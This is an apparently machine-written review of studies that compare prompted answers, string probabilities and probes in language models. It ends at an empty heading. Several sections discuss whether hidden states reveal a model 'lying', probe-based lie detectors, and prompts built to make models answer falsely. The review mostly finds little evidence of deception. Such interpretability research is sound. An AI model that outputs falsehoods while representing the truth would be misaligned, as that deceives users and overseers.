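# When prompts and internal representations disagree in pre-trained language models

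## Three ways to read an answer from a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Pre-training, the long first stage of building the model, adjusts its weights using very large amounts of text until it can predict well the next piece of text or a piece missing from a passage. To study what the model has learned, researchers can ask it a question and take its answer, or they can read the numbers it computes while producing that answer. The two methods often give different results.

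*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" (Sting is a musician who used to be in a band called The Police.) The language model gives a high probability to *yes*, but a small classifier trained to judge answers from the model's internal numbers rates *no* as more likely. The experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021 and are far weaker than current models, but studies from 2026 still report such disagreements in newer ones. Some earlier authors had likened these cases to lying, as if the model held the truth internally and output something else. To judge that interpretation, we need to know what each procedure measures.

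### From text to a probability

A fixed procedure first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens, a small network transforms the result, and the layer adds what it computed to the vector it received. In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same vector in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank", but the layers turn it into two very different vectors. A *hidden state* is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer.

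Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the last step. The model holds one output vector u(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. It multiplies the final hidden state h by each of these, which gives every token a raw score, its *logit* z(v) = h · u(v). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

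P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over all tokens w.

To write text, a language model picks a token from the next-token distribution, which gives the probability of each possible next token. It then appends that token to the input and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token.

For a question with two permitted answers, most of this distribution is irrelevant, and only the *logit margin*, m = z(YES) − z(NO), matters. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a chain in which the hidden state determines the margin and the margin's sign determines the answer, YES if positive and NO if negative. This reduces thousands of numbers to one, then to a single choice. Either step can permanently lose information about the truth, so the hidden state may well encode the correct answer even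 when the model gives the wrong one. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

### Where the answer sits in different kinds of model

Models differ in which tokens can exchange information, and this determines where a researcher has to look for an answer. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, explains that *encoder-only* models such as BERT let each token attend to all the tokens before and after it. BERT learned by filling in words hidden behind a mask marker. To get an answer from it, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?*, ended the prompt with this marker and compared the probabilities of *Yes* and *No* there.

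In a *decoder-only* model, such as GPT-2 and most of today's chat systems, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The answer comes from the last position of the prompt because only that position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. This limit on attention matters for tests of word meaning. In "the bank of the river", "river" cannot influence a decoder-only model's hidden states for "bank", whereas BERT's can draw on the whole phrase.

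*Encoder–decoder* models such as T5 combine the two designs. The encoder reads the input in both directions. The decoder uses the encoder's vectors to write text from left to right, and the answer appears in that text.

Decoder-only models now dominate, but the other designs remain in use. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) note in *Seq vs Seq* that the basic version of BERT had 90 million downloads in March 2025, and *T5Gemma 2* (2025) presents a recent encoder–decoder model. Weller and colleagues also trained pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data with the same recipe, so the two models in each pair differ only in attention pattern and training objective. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 differ in many other ways, so comparing those three cannot by itself show what the architecture contributes.

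### The query

A *query* is a prompt that asks the model for a judgement. The researcher can let the model write its answer, or can read the probabilities of the permitted answers and ignore everything else. Liu and colleagues did the latter on two of their three datasets, rescaling the probabilities of "true" and "false" so that they sum to one. With YES and NO as the options, the rescaled probability of YES depends on the margin alone:

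P(YES | YES or NO) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

The two ways of scoring a query can give different results. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed the open model Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice item and asked how many readers out of a hundred would get it right, with five numbers as the permitted replies. The model started by solving the item, putting nearly all its probability on the letter A and about five parts in a trillion on the five numbers combined. Rescaling over the five numbers still produces a tidy forecast, but it comes from a position where the model was about to write something else. When Guo and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote A and then, on the next line, 50.

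### The string probability

A *string probability* is the probability a model assigns to a word or sentence as text, with no question asked about it. For a decoder-only model, the chain rule gives this as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compare measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking it a question. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, one can feed it "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Or one can use a *metalinguistic prompt*, a query about a piece of language, by quoting the same fragment and asking, "What word is most likely to come next?" The encoder–decoder model Flan-T5 does not simply continue a text, so instead of using the chain rule,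 Hu and Levy hid each word of a sentence in turn and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the hidden words.

A string's probability alone is weak evidence of whether it is grammatical. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both are grammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain that a string's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether it expresses that message grammatically. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", which keep the message nearly constant.

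Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, express both methods as differences in log probability. Their direct measure is log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2). For the prompted measure, they ask the model which sentence is better and take log P("1") − log P("2"), averaged over both orders of presentation to remove any position preference. Because the softmax denominator cancels in the subtraction, the prompted measure is an average of two logit margins.

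### The probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general scheme. A researcher runs labelled texts through the model, collects the hidden states at some layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. The model's own weights stay as they were. Most of the probes at issue here are linear, and for a label with two values the standard choice is logistic regression:

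P(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here w contains one weight for each number in the hidden state h, and b is a single number, the bias. Training picks w and b so that the formula gives high values for correct answers and low values for incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues used the last hidden state of the final layer as h, after the model had processed a question together with a candidate answer. With more than two labels, a softmax over several linear scores replaces the formula.

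A rescaled query passes m = h · (u(YES) − u(NO)) through the same curve as a probe, so it amounts to a probe on the final hidden state whose weights come from the model's own training and whose bias is zero. Researchers choose a probe's layer, weights and bias using labelled examples, which a query usually doesn't use.

The three methods also need different levels of access to the model. Anyone with a chat window can collect written answers. String probabilities require logits, which companies withhold for most commercial models. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before their paper was accepted. Probes require hidden states, so researchers outside the companies have to work on open models.

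### Two comparisons under one name

Papers in this field describe a mismatch between prompts and representations, or between a model's external and internal answers, but these descriptions cover two different comparisons. Hu and Levy compare metalinguistic prompts with string probabilities, which they treat as internal. Liu and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, compare queries with probes, treating the hidden state as internal and the output probabilities as external. The next-token distribution is therefore internal in the first comparison and external in the second, yet Zhao and colleagues cite both earlier studies as evidence of a single discrepancy.

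Prompts and string probabilities share a *readout*, the computation that turns a represented property into an answer. Both go through the model's output layer, but the model receives different text. A query and a probe can use the same text but have different readouts. A model might show a mismatch in one of these comparisons but not the other. Suppose its string probabilities favour the grammatical sentence in every pair, but it doesn't understand the word "grammatical". Its prompted judgements would fail, and a probe on the prompt's hidden states could fail too, if the model never computed grammaticality there. The *query–probe gap*, the probe's score minus the query's score on the same items, would then be close to zero.

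### Ranking, cut-offs and confidence

The size of a gap depends on the metric. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so it depends on the threshold between YES and NO. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses the AUC to measure how often a passing attempt scores higher than a failing attempt at the same problem.

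An invented example with one true and one false statement shows how far the measures can diverge. A model has to reply YES or NO to each statement.

| Invented statement | Logit margin | Answer with cut-off at 0 | Answer with cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.7 | YES (right) | YES (right) |
| False | 0.3 | YES (wrong) | NO (right) |

Both margins are above zero, so the model answers YES twice and scores 50%, the same as chance. But the true statement has the higher margin, so the AUC is 1.0. Moving the cut-off to 0.5 makes both answers right without changing the model. A probe with the model's own weights and a bias of −0.5 would do the same. It would score 50 points higher than the query, even though it used no information from the hidden state that the margin lacked. The cut-off here was chosen using the labels; a real test has to choose it using other items. Villuri and colleagues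 found a similar case in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions and was wrong on half, but its margins ranked the valid conclusions above the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be right. In the invented example, the margins translate into a confidence in YES of 67% for the true statement and 57% for the false one. Good calibration and good ranking do not guarantee each other. A classifier that assigns 50% to every item in a balanced set is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two items apart. Doubling every margin makes a model more confident, which can worsen its calibration, without changing the ranking or the answers.

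### Why the disagreement matters

Hu and Levy cite a study that asked GPT-3 to judge the grammar of rare constructions and concluded from its replies alone that the model didn't understand even common words. They object that such a prompt tests both whether the model has learned the rule and whether it can report on it, so a wrong answer may not show missing knowledge. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues make the same point by imagining a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could have learned the structure of English as well as any other model and still be unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical.

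Readers can make the opposite mistake with probes and assume that the model uses whatever information a probe finds. Belinkov points out that the classifier and the model learn separately, so a high score shows that the hidden states carry information about a property, but not whether the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call for care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. In the Sting example, the probe's *no* shows that the hidden state contains information that helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but the model may not have used that information when it answered *yes*.

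## Prompted judgements compared with string probabilities

Hu and Levy gave six models the same material both as plain text, whose probability they measured directly, and inside a question, to see how much worse models perform when they have to report on their knowledge of language.

Three of the models were versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The other three came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Text-curie-001 was a plain next-word predictor, while OpenAI had given text-davinci-002 extra supervised training and text-davinci-003 reinforcement learning as well. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Their results therefore describe models from 2022 or earlier, and later studies have had to check how far the findings apply to newer ones.

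### Four tasks, one direct method and three prompts

| Task | Items | Direct measurement | Prompted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the true last word after the unfinished text | Probability of the same word after a question about the text |
| Word comparison | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "the interview" | Which last word is more probable | Which last word is more probable after a prompt that names both |
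| Sentence judgement | 735 minimal pairs | Which sentence is more probable | "Yes" or "No" to each sentence on its own |
| Sentence comparison | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable | "1" or "2", with both sentences in the prompt |

The news items come from March 2023, after the models' training, so no model could have memorised them. The 735 minimal pairs come from SyntaxGym (345) and BLiMP (390), two collections for testing models on English syntax.

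Each task had three metalinguistic prompts. For word prediction, one item was the fragment "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", which should continue with "wings". The direct method feeds the model only this fragment. The *simple question* puts "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" before it. The *instruction* opens with "You are a helpful writing assistant" and tells the model to name the most likely next word. Both prompts end with the fragment, so a model could give the right answer just by continuing the sentence, without following the request. The *complex question* prevents this by putting the fragment first, followed by "What is the best next word?" and then "Answer:".

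In the sentence judgement task, the direct method only has to rank two sentences, while the prompt ("Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?") needs a correct yes or no for each one separately. The two scores therefore aren't directly comparable. Hu and Levy scored the prompted answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of grammatical sentences that got a "Yes" and the share of ungrammatical ones that got a "No". Some of the difference between the methods in this task may come from a badly placed cut-off between "Yes" and "No". Sentence comparison avoids this problem because the model has to choose between the two sentences.

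### Results and exceptions

The two methods gave different scores in all the tasks, and the direct method nearly always did best, with a few exceptions. In word prediction, the smallest Flan-T5 did best with the instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the complex question. In word comparison, the two davinci models also did relatively well with the complex question.

Minimal pairs helped. Every model that scored above chance had higher prompted accuracy when it saw both sentences than when it judged them one at a time. (The direct scores were the same in both tasks, since the calculation is the same.)

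Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. In word comparison, for example, they subtracted the log probability of "interview" from that of "arrow", once after the plain fragment and once after a prompt, and correlated the two differences across all items. The correlations broadly weakened as the tasks became less like next-word prediction, in the order of the table above, and as the prompt changed from the simple question to the instruction to the complex question. Sentence comparison is last in that order, yet prompted accuracy was higher there than in sentence judgement, so better answers did not depend on closer agreement with string probability. The tasks also move from words to sentences in this order, but their format and subject matter change at the same time.

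The clearest exception came from a small trial of text-davinci-003 in Mandarin Chinese, where string probability reached an accuracy of only 0.6 in sentence comparison, against 0.8 for the prompts. Word prediction again favoured the direct method, and minimal pairs again helped. Hu and Levy point out that OpenAI had optimised the model for English. It may have scored Chinese sentences poorly without preceding text, and the Chinese text of the prompt may have helped.

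They tested only three prompts per task, and none included worked examples, which might have improved the answers. They therefore conclude only that a failed prompt doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge is missing. They don't advise against prompting in general, and they note that some questions would be hard to put in terms of probabilities.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence and gets the verb wrong still knows the rule for verbs. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models' errors can't be explained this way. In the passage that Hu and Levy quote, he writes that the models' behaviour "directly reflects their competence". People can recover from a slip with more time, he argues, but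 for a language model "further time and resources are of no use".

Hu and Levy take him to mean that a model's weights and its input fully determine the next-token distribution, and that the model computes this distribution every time it runs. They don't dispute this, but reply that one can still distinguish competence, the information in a model's string probabilities, from performance, its behaviour when prompted. The same weights produce both, but only the prompted answer requires the model to interpret a question.

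This seems right. Knowing that a computation is deterministic doesn't tell us which input makes a fair test of grammar. Katzir's remark about time also looks too strong, since Hu and Levy cite work in which models corrected their errors after seeing examples or writing out their reasoning. But the reply leaves open why string probability in particular should count as competence.

People can judge a single sentence without seeing an alternative. Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther argued in 2024 that if string probability revealed grammatical knowledge, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and that no such threshold exists.

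Hu and colleagues agree that no such threshold exists, and show why one shouldn't be expected. Let s be a grammatical sentence with message m, and s′ a version of it with one error. Under their assumptions,

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A.

Here ε is the small probability that a speaker makes an error. A, which they treat as constant, allows for the number of possible errors and for other messages whose correct wording is one error away from s′. Subtracting one line from the other removes the message:

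log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A.

The difference in probability within a minimal pair therefore reflects the error. When two sentences have different messages, the probability of the message, P(m), doesn't cancel out and can outweigh everything else. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than about several.

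The derivation predicts that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, and that the correlation should be weaker when the sentences differ more in meaning. Hu and colleagues confirmed both predictions on about 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. In English, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a much larger open model from 2024, gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences instead of comparing them within pairs, the AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences never exceeded 0.75 with any of five scoring formulas, several of which corrected for sentence length or word frequency.

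This analysis answers the claim that overlapping probabilities show a lack of grammatical knowledge, but it doesn't make string probability equivalent to a human judgement. A person can reject "The moon emerge" on sight, but the analysis gives no way to tell from that string's probability alone that it is ungrammatical.

### Smaller and larger models

Developmental psychologists have long faced a similar problem with children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question or can't hold all of it in memory. They call these obstacles *task demands*. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands also hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 open base models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Base models have been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions.

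The word prediction test used passages whose last word a reader can guess only from the whole passage. The grammar test used 650 sentence pairs from BLiMP and a set of pairs based on material by Dentella and colleagues. The prompt showed both sentences and asked which was "more grammatically correct in English". Each pair appeared in both orders.

String probability generally did better than prompting, but its lead shrank as models grew. In a regression, the effect of the method depended on model size, clearly for word prediction (p = 0.005) and only just for grammar (p = 0.046). The grammar gap was measured in log odds, ln(a / (1 − a)) for an accuracy a. This scale spreads out values near 100%, so the gap is less likely to have narrowed just because the string probability scores had no room left to rise.

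The Pythia and OLMo families did not fit the pattern for grammar. They stayed close to chance on the prompt at every size, so their gap hardly changed. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia behaved differently because it was trained on far less text, about 207 billion tokens, while most of the other families were trained on 2 trillion or more. That can't explain the OLMo results, since OLMo was trained on at least 2.5 trillion tokens.

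The study also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. The probability it gave to the correct last word soon levelled off at a high value when measured directly, but kept rising slowly when measured with a prompt. So for much of its training, the model could predict words that it could not supply when prompted. The study used only one prompt per task, so better wording might have narrowed the gap.

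Song and colleagues tested 21 newer and larger models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts, five for choosing between two sentences and three for judging one sentence at a time. String probability was still more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, but prompting was more accurate for models of that size or larger. Accuracy by string probability was similar at all sizes, so the reversal came from better answers to the prompts.

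This reversal fits poorly with the idea that string probability reflects a model's competence and the prompted answer its performance, because performance can fall short of competence but shouldn't regularly exceed it. One possible explanation is that string probability measures grammatical knowledge imperfectly, because real minimal pairs never match exactly in meaning. Another is that large models have partly separate knowledge of grammar from both the regularities they use to predict text and what they have learned from texts that discuss correct English. Song and colleagues ran a relevant test.

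### Do prompted answers reflect the model's own probabilities?

Two accurate methods can still make mistakes on different items. Song and colleagues measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. If each method picks the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of pairs because both are usually right, but kappa will be 0. Kappa in the study was around 0.25, so the pairs a model got wrong by one method only weakly predicted the pairs it got wrong by the other.

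Even a weak link between a model's answers and its string probabilities could be specific to that model. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers a question about grammar, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. Song and colleagues treat this as a test of *introspection*. But a model's answers might fit its own probabilities best only because a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Similarly, a person might guess their own tastes correctly only because the same guesses would suit anyone of their age and background.

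Their measure deals with this in four steps.

1. For every model and every minimal pair, they compute the two log-probability differences introduced earlier, a direct score from the sentences and a prompted score from the answers. They keep the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagree, since a pair that every model gets right can't tell models apart.
2. They take each model A with each model B, including A itself, and correlate A's prompted scores with B's direct scores across the pairs.
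3. They measure how alike A and B are by correlating A's direct scores with B's. No prompt enters into this.
4. They use a regression to predict the correlations of step 2 from the likeness of step 3 and from how the two models are related. Introspection would show up as an extra advantage when A and B are the same model, beyond what their likeness predicts.

The most informative comparisons are between OLMo 2 models that differ only in their random seed, which changed the order of the training data. These models are about as similar as two separately trained models can be.

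Models showed no advantage in predicting their own string probabilities. More similar models did predict each other better, so the prompted answers carried information about grammar. But after controlling for similarity, a model's answers fitted its own probabilities slightly worse than those of unrelated models. Among the OLMo models, the average correlation between prompted and direct scores was 0.145 across different models and 0.134 within the same model, a difference well within chance.

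A second experiment compared prompted judgements with string probabilities on choosing which of two words better continues a text. It used four sets of 1,000 items, drawn from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense with the word classes of real sentences, and random words. The nonsense and random items have no right answer, so the two methods can't agree on them merely because both are correct. A model's own probabilities had no advantage in any of the sets.

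Earlier work by Felix Binder and colleagues had found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. Song and colleagues reply that Binder's team had fine-tuned the models to do this and had not controlled for how similar the models were. Their own result is also limited, because the closer two models' probabilities are, the less room there is for one to show an advantage, and because the comparison across seeds covers only models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently.

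Even so, the result changes how to interpret the gap between prompted judgements and string probabilities. Hu and Levy had suggested that a prompt might fail because the model didn't access information in its probabilities. In the models that Song and colleagues tested, prompted answers showed no sign of coming from those probabilities, even when the answers were good. These follow-ups are not fully independent of the original study, since Jennifer Hu is an author of all three.

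### String probabilities compared with probes

All this work uses string probability as the standard for checking prompted judgements. Two studies from 2026 check string probability itself by comparing it with probes for grammaticality.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from news text and books and made damaged versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token to tell the originals from the damaged versions. The training used no human judgements of grammar. They applied the probe to six open base models, leaving out instruction-tuned models because instruction tuning changes the next-token distribution.

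With Llama-3.1-8B, string probability picked the right sentence in 78% of BLiMP pairs, and the probe did so in between 84% and 85%. The difference was larger when sentences were judged outside their pairs, with an AUC of about 0.6 for string probability and 0.76 for the probe. On CoLA, a collection of single sentences labelled as acceptable or not, the AUCs were about 0.69 and 0.81. According to the analysis by Hu and colleagues, string probability should do badly in these comparisons because the sentences convey different messages. The hidden state evidently contains information that helps to distinguish a faulty sentence from an unusual one, which a single probability does not do.

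The probe's lead over string probability was less clear within pairs. For OLMo-3-7B, their overall scores were almost equal, and string probability did better in seven of the twelve BLiMP categories that Wang and colleagues reported. The largest difference was for ellipsis, sentences that leave out words the reader can fill in, where string probability scored 87% and the probe 71%. String probability also did better on pairs whose sentences are both grammatical but differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". This result counts in the probe's favour, because a probe for grammar should do poorly on such pairs.

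Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a much simpler probe on 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the mean hidden state of ungrammatical sentences (μ₀) from that of grammatical ones (μ₁) to get a direction, θ = μ₁ − μ₀. After centring the hidden states on their mean, they classified a new sentence with hidden state x as grammatical if θ · x was above zero. They built the probe from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook and tested it on BLiMP.

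On minimal pairs, the probe scored up to 13.4 percentage points below string probability in small models and up to 6.9 points above it in large ones. The aggregate results favoured string probability. This seems to conflict with the study by Wang and colleagues, but the probes differ enough to account for much of the discrepancy. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on far more sentences and chose the best layer for each model, usually a middle one, while Li and Kim used only the last layer and did not try to maximise accuracy.

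Li and Kim's probe might have detected improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. To check, they rebuilt it using grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the material and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model and rose in some. Wang and colleagues likewise found only weak to moderate correlations between probe scores and string probabilities.

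Li and Kim also found that for some types of error the probe did better in nearly all the models, and for others string probability did. They conclude that information about grammar in the hidden states doesn't always reach the output probabilities, so a test based on probabilities alone may underestimate what a model represents. Hu and Levy had earlier argued that tests based on prompts may do the same.

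## Prompts and probes on true and false statements

Studies of grammar mainly compare prompted answers with string probabilities, but studies of facts mostly compare queries with probes. Two early studies raised the hope that hidden states could reveal the truth even when a model's output was false. Liu and colleagues then examined the individual disagreements behind such results and found little sign that the models were lying.

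### Truth directions without labels

A language model that learns to imitate text will also imitate common misconceptions, and one that learns from human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't spot. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems with a probe that needs no labels, so nobody has to know the answers in advance. Instead, the probe relies on the fact that the answer to a clear yes–no question can't be both "Yes" and "No".

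In their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the researchers write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻), and collect the hidden state of the last token each time. The two groups of hidden states differ in their final word as well as in truth, so the researchers subtract each group's own mean to remove the effect of the word. A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

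[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The total loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and zero for 1 and 0.

The formula contains no information about which answers are true. A probe that gave 1 to every false answer and 0 to every true one would do just as well on it, so Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations on the test questions and reported the more accurate one. This means a CCS probe's reported accuracy can't be below 50%.

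They tested six models on ten datasets, including questions about common sense, the sentiment of reviews and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the models. They left the sixth, T0, out of their averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Query | Query with balanced cut-off | CCS probe | Probe trained with labels |
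|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

For the balanced query, the researchers moved the cut-off so that each answer came up half the time. CCS beat the plain query by 8.4 points on average, but moving the cut-off alone closed more than half of that gap. Labels made a larger difference, with logistic regression trained on labelled examples of the same kind of hidden states scoring 12.5 points above CCS.

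Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer falsely by starting the prompt with questions followed by wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but on UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the balanced query fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed about as accurate as before, at 83.8%. In this one model, the hidden states still carried information about the right answers even though the outputs had become less reliable.

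Later tests of CCS have been less encouraging. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied it to LLaMA 30b with plain facts and their negations. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%, usually because the probe had learned which sentence contained the negation. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS probes trained on Llama-2-7b, from 30 random starting points per dataset, didn't reliably find a good solution on all nine datasets. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS with the best layer reached 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a newer method that also uses no labels reached 91%.

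Levinstein and Herrmann explain such failures by pointing out that any yes-or-no property is consistent in this sense. For example, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't sum to one, so a probe can satisfy the formula without finding truth. They add that the confidence loss rewards extreme values regardless of how certain the model is, so the outputs of a CCS probe shouldn't be treated as the model's own confidence.

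### Classifiers trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used the more common method of training a probe on labeled statements. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and "Indium is in the Lanthanide group". Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning what true statements about one topic look like.

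Probes on the best layer had an average accuracy of 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. When OPT was asked directly whether a statement was true, its accuracy was at most 52%. Adding three or five worked examples raised this only to 54%, even after Azaria and Mitchell corrected for OPT's preference for the word "true". They concluded that the model internally represents whether a statement is accurate, and they described what it "believes" and "knows", putting both words in quotation marks.

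The probe did worse on statements that OPT had written. On 245 of these, about half of them true, its accuracy ranged from 56% to 64% depending on the layer. It had rated too many statements as true. With a stricter cut-off, chosen using 30% of the statements, its accuracy on the rest was between 65% and 71%. GPT-4, when simply asked to mark each statement true or false, got 84% right. Prompting a model can therefore easily beat probing a much less capable one.

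Azaria and Mitchell attribute false statements to the way language models generate text, not to an intention to deceive, despite their paper's title, "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". A model commits to one token at a time, and an early choice can leave it without a natural way to finish the sentence correctly. After "Pluto is the smallest", GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest by mass. A single wrong continuation can also be more probable than any one of several correct ones, and random sampling sometimes picks a poor word. In each case, the hidden states could show that the sentence is false once it is complete, even if nothing showed this when the model chose the words.

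### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu and colleagues tested the claim that such gaps show that a model is lying. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on three datasets. BoolQ has yes–no questions, SciQ has science exam questions, and CREAK has true and false claims that call for a mix of facts and common sense. For the query, they used the model's answer probabilities, and they trained the linear probe on labelled examples of the same task.

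The probe was more accurate in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.7 and 20.6 percentage points. These totals show little about individual questions. A five-point lead could mean that the probe corrected 5% of the model's answers and introduced no errors, or that it corrected 25% and introduced errors in another 20%. Only the first case would fit the idea that the probe detects truth that the model represents internally but does not output.

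For each question, Liu and colleagues therefore compared the probability that the query gave to the correct answer with the probability that the probe gave to it. They divided the disagreements into three kinds. Suppose the question is whether Sting is a police officer, so the correct answer is *no*. The probabilities in these examples are invented.

- *Confabulation* means that one of the two is unsure. The query might give *no* a probability of 48% and the probe 90%. The model's answer is *yes*, but only just. The same can happen with the roles reversed, when the probe is the one that is guessing.
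- *Heterogeneity* means that the query and the probe do better on different questions. The query might give *no* 40% and the probe 65%, while on a question about chemistry the query gives the correct answer 70% and the probe 45%.
- *Deception*, a label that Liu and colleagues use with reservations, means that the query is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Here the query might give *no* 5% and the probe 95%.

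Liu and colleagues found that confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for far more of the disagreement between prompts and probes than deception, the third kind. Deception should make up much of the disagreement if outputs concealed information that the models represented internally and probes could detect it. When the two methods disagreed, at least one usually gave a low-confidence answer.

They also plotted the two probabilities against each other. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the query confidently wrong didn't form a distinct cluster, and the plots were fairly symmetric about the diagonal where the query and probe agree. Many questions that the probe got right and the query got wrong were matched by questions where the reverse was true. We wouldn't say the probe was lying in those reverse cases, so it seems more natural to treat the query and the probe as two imperfect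 predictors that make different mistakes.

### Calibration and combined predictions

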